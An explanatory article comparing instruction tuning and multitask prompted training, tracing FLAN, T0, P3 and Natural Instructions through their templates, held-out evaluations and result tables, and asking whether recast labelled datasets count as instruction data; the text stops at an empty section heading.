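# Instruction tuning and multitask prompted training: what the terms mean and whether recast datasets count as instruction data

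## How a labelled dataset becomes a set of prompts

Instruction tuning trains a language model further on pairs of instructions and answers, so that it will carry out tasks that a user describes in words. In 2021 two research groups did this by taking existing natural language processing (NLP) datasets, built for tasks such as classifying, translating and summarising text, and rewriting the records as prompts with answers. One group called the method instruction tuning and the other called it multitask prompted training. From 2022 researchers also used "instruction" for requests that people had written themselves, and they have mixed the two senses ever since.

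Suppose a researcher has a dataset of film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". The researcher adds the question "Is this review positive or negative?" to every review, makes the label the answer, and trains a model on the result. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) quotes nearly the same wording, "Is this review negative or positive?", from a 2018 collection. Has the model been trained on instructions, or only on the old labels in a new format?

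It is arguable whether a labelled dataset recast as prompts counts as instruction data. Recasting leaves the information in the labels unchanged, and because every example has the same question, a model trained on this dataset alone can ignore it. If a second dataset is added, such as articles to summarise, the question helps the model tell the two tasks apart, but an arbitrary code such as "task 7" would work equally well. A question in English does more than a code only if the model can also respond to questions about tasks that were absent from its training, and nobody can tell that from the prompt alone.

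### Base models, prompts and natural language inference

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Before fine-tuning, a base model continues whatever text it receives, and the most likely continuation of a request often does not fulfil it. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked a base model with 137 billion parameters to translate "The dog runs." into French. It continued in English with "The dog runs after the cat". The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, attributes this difficulty to the training text, in which a question may be followed by an elaboration, or a denial that the question matters, rather than an answer.

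Users of base models therefore learned to write prompts that look like a document with its end missing. A zero-shot prompt contains the task and the new input but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts a handful of solved examples in front. If instruct(*x*) stands for an input with its instruction and ⊕ for joining texts together, a few-shot prompt with *k* examples is

instruct(*x*₁) ⊕ *y*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ instruct(*x*ₖ) ⊕ *y*ₖ ⊕ instruct(*x*).

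Neither kind of prompting changes the model's parameters. "Zero-shot" describes only the prompt used at test time. A model trained on thousands of film reviews can still be tested zero-shot on a new one, so researchers who make a claim about new tasks also need to state which tasks they kept out of training.

The task most often held out of training is natural language inference, or NLI. An NLI record has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and a label for the relation between them. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if neither holds. The dataset MNLI has 392,702 such records for training. One pairs the premise "I hate pigeons." with the hypothesis "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity." and has the label "entailment". In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task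 Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) argue that NLI suits a test of generalisation because most people find the task intuitive without ever having been taught it.

### One loss for every dataset

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Write *x* for the prompt and *y*₁, …, *y*_T for the tokens of the answer, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss, which training pushes down, is

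$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before position *t*. At each position the model assigns a probability to the correct next token, given the prompt and the correct answer so far. Suppose the answer is the single token "yes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The loss is −log 0.2, about 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11.

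A labelled dataset enters this formula through a template, a fixed wording with slots. Sanh and colleagues define templates as functions that map a data record to an input text and a target text. For a record *r*, an input template *f* and a target template *g*, the prompt is *x* = *f*(*r*) and the answer is *y* = *g*(*r*), so the loss becomes −log *p*(*g*(*r*) | *f*(*r*)), summed token by token as before. A dataset converted this way is a recast dataset. Templates can also swap the roles of text and label. The Alignment Newsletter gives the example of the prompt "Write a negative movie review", with a review labelled negative as the answer.

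The formula is the same when one person writes the request *x* and another writes the reply *y*, or when a language model generates the request, because the loss has no term for where *x* and *y* came from. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's preferences between answers, has a different objective, but it is a separate stage, and developers who use it commonly run SFT first.

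The published methods train models to maximize the likelihood of the answer text, with one small variation. The 2018 collection already used the negative log-likelihood of the answer tokens as its loss. Google's T5 model of 2019 was trained by maximum likelihood on every task, which is equivalent to minimizing that loss. Sanh and colleagues also used maximum likelihood, on the target text only. A 2021 method for yes/no questions uses only the first answer token and rescales the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" so that they add up to one.

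"Instruction tuning" and "multitask prompted training" therefore refer to the same training objective. Uses of the terms differ in what researchers claim the resulting model can do and in the data. For example, a recast label is often a single word and adds one or two terms to the sum, while a written reply of three paragraphs adds hundreds. Unless the training code corrects for length, a small number of long replies can outweigh a large number of labels.

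Prompt tuning and multitask prompt tuning are different from instruction tuning and multitask prompted training, despite the similar names. Prompt tuning leaves the model's parameters unchanged and learns a short series of numerical vectors that take the place of words in front of the input. Multitask prompt tuning learns such vectors from several tasks at once. The vectors need not correspond to any words, so there is no instruction for a person to read or write. Prompt tuning can also be applied to an instruction-tuned model. Wei and colleagues applied it to their base model and to its instruction-tuned version, using 32 training examples from RTE, an NLI dataset with two possible labels. The base model reached 52.4% accuracy, barely better than random guessing, and the instruction-tuned model reached 83.0%, although its instruction tuning had included no NLI data.

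### Precursors, 2018 to 2021

Researchers were putting many tasks into one textual form before either term existed. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) recast ten tasks as question answering, including translation, summarisation, sentiment analysis and NLI. Each record in its collection, decaNLP, had a question, a context and an answer. For NLI, the context was the premise, and the question was the hypothesis followed by "Entailment, neutral, or contradiction?" McCann and colleagues argued that questions in ordinary language would let a model generalise to completely new tasks through related task descriptions.

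Their results were narrower than that. Without further training, the model scored 62% on SNLI, a second NLI dataset, and 82.1% and 80.8% on Amazon and Yelp reviews. It had already trained on NLI and sentiment, so only the texts were new. It also handled questions in which the experimenters replaced "positive" and "negative" with "happy" and "angry", because it had learned to copy its answer from the question. The earlier training helped with two tasks outside the ten, translating English to Czech and recognizing names in text, but the model needed further fine-tuning for them because the wording of a question was not enough.

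*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, which marked each task with a short prefix instead of a question. Every task had text as its input and output, even one with numeric labels, where a similarity score of 2.57 became the string "2.6". Some prefixes look like instructions, such as "translate English to German:", while others are plainly tags, such as "sst2 sentence:", which names the sentiment dataset SST-2. Changing the exact wording of a prefix made little difference, as one would expect if the prefix works as a tag, since the model can learn what each string means from a whole training set. A task without a training set has no prefix whose meaning the model has learned in this way. Raffel and colleagues were studying transfer, in which the model trains further on each target task, and did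 not set out to test new tasks zero-shot.

A year later, *UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) removed the prefixes as well, but covered only question answering. The model had to infer from the question itself whether to copy a phrase from a passage, compose an answer, choose from a list or reply yes or no. Khashabi and colleagues trained it on eight datasets and tested it on twelve others, where it averaged 60.7 points, against 45.8 for the best model trained on a single format. All twelve used formats covered in training, and the model did far worse without that coverage. When Khashabi and colleagues left out BoolQ, the only yes/no dataset in the training mixture, the score on BoolQ fell from 90.2 to 8.3. Random guessing between yes and no would have scored about 50, so the model was evidently producing other kinds of answer. One BoolQ question is "Was America the first country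 to have a president?", which an English speaker would recognise as a yes/no question without seeing any training examples.

Meta-tuning came closest to the methods that followed. In *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning*, Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021) collected 43 classification datasets and wrote 441 yes/no questions for their labels, such as "Does the tweet contain irony?" and "Is this a spam?" They grouped similar datasets and never trained and tested on the same group, so a model trained on hotel reviews was not tested on film reviews. On AUC-ROC, which measures how well a model ranks "yes" cases above "no" cases (0.5 is chance), the meta-tuned model beat a UnifiedQA model of the same size by an average of 3.3 percentage points. A model that started from random rather than pretrained parameters scored 0.503, about chance. Zhong and colleagues concluded that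 the model gains the ability in pretraining and that meta-tuning teaches it to use that ability to answer questions.

Two of their observations bear on whether the model was following the question. When they trained for twenty times as many steps, performance on unseen tasks dropped by about 3 points, and they suspected that the model had begun to memorise which question belonged to which training task. If so, enough training can reduce an English question to a tag that identifies its task. They also found that "Does this post support atheism?" gave much lower accuracy than "Is the post against having religious beliefs?", though both questions stood for the same label. The method's most obvious limit was its format. It could handle new questions about a text only if the answer was yes or no, so it could not request a summary or a translation. Sanh and colleagues made the same objection to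 single-format methods in general, including UnifiedQA, because such methods cannot handle tasks that do not fit their format.

### One record in four formats

The pigeon record from MNLI can be written in each of the main styles. P3 is the collection of templates that Sanh and colleagues used, and FLAN is Wei and colleagues' model. The user's request and its reply are invented.

| Style | Prompt (*x*) | Answer (*y*) |
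|---|---|---|
| T5 prefix | mnli premise: I hate pigeons. hypothesis: My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity. | entailment |
| P3-style template | If I hate pigeons. is true, is it also true that My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity.? | yes |
| FLAN-style template | Premise: I hate pigeons. Hypothesis: My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity. Does the premise entail the hypothesis? OPTIONS: - yes - it is not possible to tell - no | yes |
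| User's request | I'm trimming a column about city birds. The writer says "I hate pigeons." and two lines later "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity." Does the second bit add anything or can I cut it? | Cut it. Anyone who hates pigeons already feels animosity towards them, so the line only repeats the point in stiffer language. |

The two sentences about pigeons, the relation between them and the loss are the same in every row. In the T5, P3 and FLAN rows, a program can produce both prompt and answer from the record, and it can do this for all 392,702 training records without anyone reading them. The P3 row has a full stop in mid-sentence because the slots here hold the raw fields. Real templates can include code to fix this.

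Turning the dataset into prompts first changes where the task is stated. The prefix "mnli" is meaningless to anyone who doesn't know the dataset. Any reader of English can understand the P3 question, but it doesn't indicate that "maybe" is the expected answer for neutral pairs. Wei and colleagues listed the permitted answers in the FLAN version to address a scoring problem. Classifiers built on language models are commonly scored by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the model divides the probability of an affirmative answer among "yes", "yup" and "definitely", "no" can score higher than "yes" even when an affirmative answer is more likely overall. Listing the answers trains the model to put its probability on those words. McCann and colleagues got a similar effect in 2018 by naming the classes in the question.

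The user's request, by contrast, needs more than the label can supply. The editor wants to know whether to cut a line, and entailment is one step towards the reply. The label "entailment" doesn't provide the advice, the reason or the tone, so a person or another model has to write the reply.

A researcher could turn the message about the column on city birds into a template by adding slots and setting the answers to "Cut it" and "Keep it". Any single example might then pass for a real request, but the dataset as a whole would not, since it would contain the same editor with the same column 392,702 times. Whether a prompt is human-written in the sense that matters here thus depends less on how it reads than on how the collection was made and whether its variety matches that of people's real requests. Zhong and colleagues raised this point about their own work in 2021. Three of them, all computer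 science students, had written the 441 questions, and they warned that such authors might not represent the system's eventual users.

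## FLAN and T0: one training procedure under two names

In September 2021, Wei and colleagues at Google published FLAN, short for Finetuned Language Net. Sanh and colleagues followed in October with T0. An earlier method from Zhong and colleagues had required every task to fit a yes/no question. The FLAN and T0 teams instead gave each dataset its own templates, so that one model could label a review, summarise an article or answer a question in free text. Both teams then tested their models on kinds of task they had kept out of training.

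The FLAN and T0 studies both report 62 datasets sorted into 12 groups. They differ in their base models, who wrote the templates, and how they held out tasks.

| | FLAN | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' term | instruction tuning | multitask prompted training |
| Base model | 137 billion parameters, decoder-only | 11 billion parameters, encoder-decoder (a T5 variant) |
| Templates | ten per dataset, written by the authors | about eight per dataset, written by volunteers |
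| Held out | one cluster at a time, with a new model for each | four tasks at once, from a single model |
| Scores | average over templates, and the best template on development data | median over templates |

An encoder-decoder model has one component that reads the prompt and another that writes the answer. A decoder-only model treats prompt and answer as one continuous text.

### FLAN's clusters and templates

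Wei and colleagues grouped their datasets by task into clusters such as NLI, translation, summarisation, sentiment analysis and closed-book question answering (answering from memory), and put the rest in a miscellaneous cluster. They wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset, most of them one sentence long. Up to three of the ten could reverse the task by giving the model the label and asking for the text. They wrote templates for each dataset rather than each cluster because datasets in the same cluster differ slightly. For example, one contains film reviews and another contains Yelp reviews.

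Training used a randomly chosen template for each record and at most 30,000 records from each dataset, which is less than 8% of MNLI's 392,702. Instruction tuning took less than 2% as many steps as pretraining.

The team tested FLAN on each cluster using a model fine-tuned only on the others. The NLI scores come from a model fine-tuned without NLI data, and the translation scores come from another model fine-tuned without translation data. "FLAN" therefore refers to several models, and no single one produced all the published results. If another cluster overlapped with the one being tested, the team left that out of training too. For example, it excluded a cluster that mixes reading comprehension with commonsense reasoning whenever it tested either skill.

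### What FLAN gained, and over what

The main comparison was with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter base model that OpenAI described in 2020. Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On several, including RTE, BoolQ and the adversarial NLI dataset ANLI, it also beat GPT-3 by a large margin when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples and FLAN's did not.

The count of 20 is based on the template that scored best on each dataset's development data, usually 200 labelled records from the held-out task. On the NLI dataset CB, FLAN averaged 64.1% over its templates and scored 83.9% with the chosen one, though CB has only 56 test records, so the difference is about eleven records. The two teams also used "zero-shot" differently. For two reading-comprehension datasets, DROP and SQuADv2, GPT-3's zero-shot prompts included solved questions about the same passage, and Wei and colleagues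 marked those scores as not comparable.

Comparing FLAN with its own base model is more informative, because fine-tuning is the main difference between them. Without solved examples (zero-shot), the base model scored 51.0% on the sentiment dataset SST-2, where guessing gives 50%, and FLAN averaged 92.6%. But the base model reached 92.3% with five solved examples in its prompt, so it could already classify sentiment and mainly needed to be shown what to do. English-to-French translation shows the same pattern. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, the base model scored 11.2 zero-shot and 31.5 with five examples, and FLAN scored 32.9 zero-shot. In both cases, instruction tuning improved on the base model's zero-shot score about as much as five solved examples did, which fits the view of Zhong and colleagues that the ability comes from pretraining.

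Supervised models, which were trained on the task itself, still outperformed FLAN on most datasets, as Wei and colleagues acknowledged. On MNLI, FLAN averaged 51.1%, compared with 92.2% for a supervised model and 33.3% for guessing.

Instruction tuning helped least on tasks that resemble pretraining. Some tests of commonsense and coreference (working out which person or thing a word refers to) only require the model to finish a sentence or a story, and FLAN improved on its base model in only three of seven such tasks. Its score rose from 79.5% to 92.2% on StoryCloze, in which the model picks the ending of a four-sentence story. It fell from 57.0% to 56.4% on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the next part of a longer passage, and from 68.3% to 67.3% on Winogrande, a coreference test. Wei and colleagues suggested that an instruction is "largely redundant" when the task is to continue the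 text, because a base model does that anyway.

### T0 and the Public Pool of Prompts

Sanh and colleagues wanted their model to handle prompts worded in many ways, and they had no settled theory of what makes a prompt work. They therefore put out an open call for prompt templates through BigScience, a year-long research project outside the large technology companies. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in 8 countries contributed to the resulting collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3).

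The reported number of prompts in the pool varies with the date and the version of the paper. The final version of the T0 paper lists 1,939 prompts for 171 datasets, and another version lists 2,073 for 177. *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022), which describes the software behind the pool, lists 2,052 prompts for 170 datasets as of January 2022, when almost 50 people had contributed. In these counts, a "prompt" is a template with notes about it, not a filled-in text.

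A contributor to P3 browsed a dataset, wrote a template and immediately saw what it produced from real records. The template could contain simple logic, such as skipping records it didn't suit or picking one of several valid answers. The contributor then noted whether the template kept the dataset's original task and whether it listed the permitted answers, and wrote more variants. The guidelines encouraged five to ten per dataset. Another contributor reviewed each template before it entered the pool.

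The rules for wording instructions were loose. A template had to state the task clearly enough for an adult without specialist knowledge to understand it, and it could not be pure code. The T0 team also removed templates that required counting or numbering, so a model would copy a phrase from a passage instead of giving its position. The rules for answers were stricter. Bach and colleagues wanted the target to contain only the answer, and moved any lead-in such as "The answer is" into the prompt. This avoided confusion between equivalent answers and kept the training answers as bare as they were in the original datasets.

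Many contributors wrote templates that changed the original task. For a question-answering dataset, a template might supply the passage and the answer and require a question. In January 2022 the pool averaged 7.6 prompts per dataset or part of a dataset, 5.6 of which kept the original task.

Bach and colleagues describe P3 as a collection of "human-written prompts" to distinguish them from prompts that a program finds by searching or that consist of learned vectors. People wrote the templates and a program filled them in for every record, so the phrase doesn't mean that a person composed each request because they wanted something done.

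Some templates do look like such requests. Quora Question Pairs is a dataset of question pairs labelled for whether they mean the same thing. One contributor wrote a template for it in the voice of a Quora administrator who can merge duplicate posts, ending with "Can I merge these two questions?" This reads much more like the editor's message about the pigeon column than "Are these paraphrases?" does, but it has the same limitation once a program fills it in for every record.

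### Training and testing T0

T5 was originally pretrained to fill in words cut from a text, which is unlike writing an answer to a prompt. Sanh and colleagues therefore started from a version that other researchers had trained for another 100 billion tokens on ordinary text prediction. They fine-tuned it on 39 datasets from eight kinds of task, for 12,200 steps of about a million input tokens each. They chose the stopping point using only the model's scores on the training datasets. They also reported the median score across all of a dataset's test prompts, instead of the best score, to avoid using held-out data to choose prompts.

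Sanh and colleagues held out NLI, coreference, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation (telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences). They held out sentence completion partly because it might be too similar to NLI. They kept paraphrase identification in training, although Wei and colleagues had excluded it in some experiments as too similar to NLI. Sanh and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that entailment runs in one direction and paraphrase in both. One of them checked ANLI and RTE by hand and found almost no entailed pairs that were also paraphrases. They conceded that some question-answering datasets in training might contain entailment or coreference questions, since nobody could inspect them all.

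The table gives median accuracy in per cent. "One template" is an 11-billion-parameter model trained with a single, randomly chosen template for each dataset.

| Held-out dataset | Guessing | Untuned T5, 11B | One template, 11B | T0, 11B | T0, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (NLI) | 50.0 | 51.8 | 79.2 | 81.2 | 64.1 |
| CB (NLI) | 33.3 | 33.9 | 50.9 | 78.6 | 50.0 |
| ANLI, round 1 (NLI) | 33.3 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 44.7 | 33.7 |
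| ANLI, round 2 (NLI) | 33.3 | 32.9 | 38.2 | 39.4 | 33.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 (NLI) | 33.3 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 42.4 | 33.3 |
| COPA (completion) | 50.0 | 55.0 | 87.5 | 90.8 | 74.9 |
| StoryCloze (completion) | 50.0 | 48.9 | 93.0 | 94.7 | 85.1 |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 25.0 | 27.7 | 33.3 | 33.7 | 27.5 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50.0 | 50.7 | 57.2 | 60.5 | 50.5 |
| WSC (coreference) | 50.0 | 57.7 | 56.3 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
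| WiC (word sense) | 50.0 | 50.2 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 50.4 |

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of the eleven datasets with about a sixteenth as many parameters. It fell short on HellaSwag and Winogrande, two of the completion-style tests on which FLAN had also failed to improve. T0's gains over the untuned T5 varied widely. It nearly solved StoryCloze, where T5 had scored at chance, but gained less than ten points on WiC and the harder rounds of ANLI.

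Sanh and colleagues then tested Wei's conjecture about redundant instructions by removing the instructions from their HellaSwag and Winogrande prompts. T0's score on HellaSwag rose from 33.7% to 57.9%, level with FLAN's, while its score on Winogrande barely changed, at 62.2%. The HellaSwag instructions were therefore harmful rather than just redundant, even though T0 had been fine-tuned on prompts with instructions.

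GPT-3 was more sensitive to prompt wording than its published scores suggest. Sanh and colleagues gave it the ten RTE prompts they had used to test T0. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the prompt from its own paper, below the published 63.5%, and a median of 53.0% with the other nine, close to guessing. These results make T0's median of 81.2% more impressive and suggest that GPT-3's published figures came from carefully chosen prompts.

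Two further models, T0+ and T0++, used larger training mixtures. T0+ added ten datasets on which OpenAI had evaluated GPT-3, and T0++ added six more from SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests. Some of the additions belonged to held-out tasks, so only NLI stayed wholly unseen. On 13 of 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult tasks contributed by many researchers, at least one of the three T0 models beat every baseline language model. The tasks included logic puzzles and telling true statements from common misconceptions. T0++ still answered "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism.

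### More templates or more datasets

The FLAN and T0 teams got different results when they tested whether training with more varied instruction wordings helps. One would expect it to help if a model learns from the wording. Wei and colleagues trained versions of FLAN with one, four or ten templates per dataset and found almost no difference. They had written ten to keep the model from overfitting to any one wording, and called the result striking. They guessed that models of this size do not easily overfit to a single task.

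Sanh and colleagues found that variety did help. Increasing the number of templates per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 raised the median score across test prompts on eight of eleven held-out datasets and narrowed the spread on seven. They then added the templates that departed from the original task, which brought the average to about eight per dataset. They reported that the median rose further on nine datasets, although the medians they list rise on eight. The largest gain was on CB, where the median rose from 50.9% to 64.3% and then to 78.6%.

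Still, most of T0's improvement came from the first template. Using one template per dataset raised RTE from 51.8% to 79.2% and StoryCloze from 48.9% to 93.0%. The additional templates added two points or less on each.

Adding datasets had a clearer effect in FLAN than in T0. With the same seven training clusters, using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised FLAN's average on held-out clusters by almost 10%. Adding clusters also helped, except for sentiment analysis, and performance was still rising at the seventh. For T0, Sanh and colleagues reported that the medians on five held-out datasets rose each time the training mixture grew, from 39 datasets to 49 and then 55. Their full list of scores does not support this for the first step, since T0+ has a lower median than T0 on CB, on the third round of ANLI and on RTE, where it fell from 81.2% to 65.0%. T0++ has a higher median than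 T0 on all five NLI datasets. Adding datasets also did not reliably make the model less sensitive to prompt wording.

### Two names and two claims

The two terms appeared in papers a month apart, and each team described the other's work in its own terms, as the same kind of training. Sanh and colleagues wrote that FLAN used largely the same method, which they called multitask prompted training. Wei and colleagues, in a later revision, listed T0 among studies of "finetuning with instructions". They also described instruction tuning as a formulation of multitask learning, an older idea in which one model trains on several tasks together.

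OpenAI was already using the word "instruct" commercially for its Instruct Series, a set of models offered in beta without a research paper. Wei and colleagues had only the examples on OpenAI's website, from which they judged that the product had goals similar to their own. They may well have been right about the goals, but they could not have known at the time whether the training data were similar.

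The terms do imply different things about what the model learns. Wei and colleagues held that instruction tuning teaches a large model to follow instructions, including those for tasks it has never seen. They regarded T5's prefixes as little more than dataset tags, and said that FLAN's prompts resembled the way one would ask a person to do the task.

Sanh and colleagues called this explanation the leading hypothesis but declined to adopt it. They remained "agnostic as to why prompts support generalization" and claimed only that prompts are a natural format for multitask training and work in practice. They had reason to be cautious, because Albert Webson, one of the lead authors, had just published experiments with Ellie Pavlick that cast doubt on whether models understand their prompts at all.

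Wei and colleagues' published examples give some support to the stronger claim. The researchers gave FLAN a sentence about John reading a paper and told it to change the verb to "eat" and the subject to Noam Chomsky, a task that no dataset in the mixture has. FLAN wrote that Noam Chomsky was eating the paper. When the researchers reversed a question about a text's sentiment, FLAN reversed its answer.

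FLAN also failed at some simple instructions. It could not return the second word of a sentence. When told to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead, as if the name of a language had been enough to trigger translation. Longer writing needed extra steps. To get a story about a carrot, the team generated sixteen versions with a minimum length and kept the most probable. A few selected outputs are not enough to tell whether a model follows instructions or recognises which familiar task a prompt resembles. Testing that requires changing the instructions in training.

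### FLAN without its instructions

Wei and colleagues trained two versions of the model without the templates. The first saw only inputs and outputs, so a translation example was an English sentence followed by its French equivalent, with nothing to indicate that the task was translation. In the second, a tag before each input named the task and dataset, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". They tested the tag-trained model once with ordinary instructions and once with tags.

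The table gives average scores on the held-out clusters. The last row averages the untuned base model's published scores on the same datasets, obtained with GPT-3-style prompts. This row was not part of the original experiment.

| Prompts in fine-tuning | Prompts at test | NLI | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
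| No template | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Tags | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Tags | Tags | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| No fine-tuning | GPT-3-style prompts | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that instructions are crucial to performance on unseen tasks. The gap of nearly 18 points between FLAN and the no-template model is weaker support for this than it looks, because FLAN was fine-tuned with instructions, while the no-template model first received them at test time. The no-template model may have done badly because the prompts were unfamiliar, not because it had learned less about the tasks. Its average was about the same as the base model's without fine-tuning. Testing it without instructions would not have solved the problem, because an English sentence alone doesn't indicate whether the model should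 translate, classify or summarise it.

The model trained and tested with tags is a fairer comparison, since the form of its prompts doesn't change between training and testing. It trails FLAN by 8.2 points, less than half the no-template model's gap. The gap is large in reading comprehension and closed-book questions, and smaller in translation.

The tag model did better than FLAN on NLI, 60.2 against 56.2. Wei and colleagues attribute this largely to CB, a dataset with 56 test records, where the tag model scored 83.9% and FLAN averaged 64.1%. CB is one of five datasets in the NLI average, so a 19.8-point difference on it shifts the average by 4.0 points, which is the whole gap. The two models therefore had the same average on the other four datasets. On ANLI and RTE, training with full instructions had no measurable advantage over training with tags.

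The tag-trained model also scored about as well with instructions (46.6) as with the tags used in its fine-tuning (47.0), although that fine-tuning included no instructions. On translation and closed-book questions, it scored higher with instructions. Some of the ability to use an instruction must therefore come from something other than training on instructions, most likely pretraining.

The tags also carry meaning. "Translation" and "French" are English words, and a model can use them to work out what a new tag stands for, which it could not do with an arbitrary code such as "task 7". The tag condition is therefore closer to a test of terse wording against full sentences than of meaningless labels against meaningful ones. The experiment shows that, for this model, fine-tuning on full instructions helped with three of the four held-out clusters. It leaves open whether the model was using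 the meaning of those instructions, which later experiments tested by altering their wording.

### Why small models gained in one study and lost in the other

Wei and colleagues repeated their procedure on models of five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. All of them improved on the tasks in the training mixture. On held-out tasks, the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters improved substantially, while those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. They suggested that learning the roughly forty training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, whereas a large model has capacity left to learn to follow instructions in general.

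T0's results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. T0 has 11 billion parameters, not many more than the 8 billion at which FLAN's method hurt performance, and its mixture of 39 datasets was about the same size as FLAN's. Sanh and colleagues also reported gains for a model with 3 billion parameters. If learning forty tasks uses up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, it should also use up the capacity of one with 3 billion.

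The smaller T0 generalized to fewer new tasks than the larger one. It reached 85.1% on StoryCloze, 74.9% on COPA and 64.1% on RTE, well above an untuned T5 almost four times its size. But it was at or near chance on Winogrande, WiC and all three rounds of ANLI, and only slightly above chance on HellaSwag.

Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations for the disagreement. One is their base model, an encoder-decoder first trained to fill in missing words. Earlier comparisons had repeatedly found this to be the more effective form of pretraining. Sanh and colleagues did not test this explanation by training a decoder-only model on their own mixture.

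Their other explanation is that P3's templates were more varied in length and more inventive, like the one with the Quora administrator. This might also explain the disagreement about whether additional templates help. It fits less well with their own results for a model trained on one template per dataset, which still improved on ten of the eleven held-out datasets, often by a wide margin. That model had far less variety to learn from, although its templates came from many contributors, so the wording still varied between datasets. P3's templates were also not especially long, averaging 14.4 tokens excluding the slots.

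The base models' initial performance may matter too. The untuned T5 was close to chance on most of the held-out datasets, so fine-tuning could hardly lower its scores there. FLAN's largest base model scored 79.5% on StoryCloze and 73.3% on RTE before instruction tuning. If the 8-billion-parameter version also began above chance, fine-tuning could have damaged abilities that the untuned T5 had never shown. Neither team fine-tuned both kinds of base model at the same size on the same templates, which would be needed to separate these explanations.

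## Natural Instructions: directions first written for human annotators

The FLAN and T0 teams wrote their instructions for datasets that were already finished. Many NLP datasets had earlier instructions, which their creators wrote for the crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) who produced the records. Natural Instructions, a dataset from 2021, reuses those directions. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, its creators, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2022), asked whether a model could learn a new task from directions that had been enough for a person.

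Natural Instructions is hard to classify. Its directions are closer to a user's request than a P3 template is, because researchers wrote them to get work done, before the records existed. But it is still a recast dataset, since it puts each set of directions in front of up to 6,500 existing records and uses the original annotations as answers. The directions also reflect what dataset builders need. Eight of the 61 tasks ask for a wrong answer to a question, which helps in making a multiple-choice test but is something few users would request.

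### From worker directions to a schema

Mishra and colleagues obtained the directions and raw data for nine datasets from their creators and split the work into the steps crowdworkers had carried out. The question-answering dataset QASC had seven steps, such as writing a fact, combining two facts and writing a question. MC-TACO, which concerns the timing of events, had 19. The 61 resulting tasks contain 193,000 records.

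The team then sorted the text into a fixed schema with fields for a title, a one-sentence prompt, a definition, things to avoid, points to emphasise, and positive and negative examples with reasons. In one MC-TACO task, the worker reads a sentence and writes a question about how long an event lasts. The sentence must not answer the question outright, so the negative example for "He spent two hours on his homework" is "How long did he do his homework?"

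Models received an edited version of the directions the workers had read. The team corrected mistakes, cut repetition, and added missing explanations and negative examples, which took about three to five hours per task. The original directions averaged 2,500 tokens and the edited ones 950. Some of the original text made sense only to a worker filling in a web form. DROP's workers, for instance, read that an AI in the background would also try to answer each question, and that they could not submit a question if the AI gave the same answer as they did.

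Editing the directions raised GPT-3's score on a QASC task from 3.7 to 51.3. These scores, and most of those below, are ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a model's answer matches the words and word order of a reference answer.

### How much the directions helped

In the main experiment, Mishra and colleagues trained BART, an encoder-decoder model with 140 million parameters, on 49 tasks and tested it on the other 12. It scored 13 when trained and tested without instructions and 32 with the full schema. Models trained separately on each test task's own data averaged 66, which the team used as an estimated upper bound. The training set included tasks from the same categories as the test tasks, since the team had held out two tasks from each of six categories. When they held out every question-generation task instead, the scores were 6 without instructions and 17 with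 them.

A model without instructions has to guess the task from the input, so the gain of 19 points overstates what detailed directions contribute. The schema's one-sentence prompt is a better baseline because it is about as informative as a one-line template. The model averaged 20 with that prompt and 30 when the definition was added. Roughly three-quarters of this improvement came from classification, where the score rose from 7 to 50. In the other five categories, the change ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of eight. Classification probably gained the most because its task definitions name the permitted labels, as FLAN's lists of options did.

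Removing negative examples from the prompts raised BART's score from 32 to 35 and GPT-3's from 24 to 44, which put GPT-3 nine points ahead. Mishra and colleagues emphasised that BART had beaten a model more than a thousand times its size, but it did so only when the prompts included negative examples. The GPT-3 engine they used was called "davinci-instruct", so it may already have had instruction training.

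### Super-NaturalInstructions and Tk-Instruct

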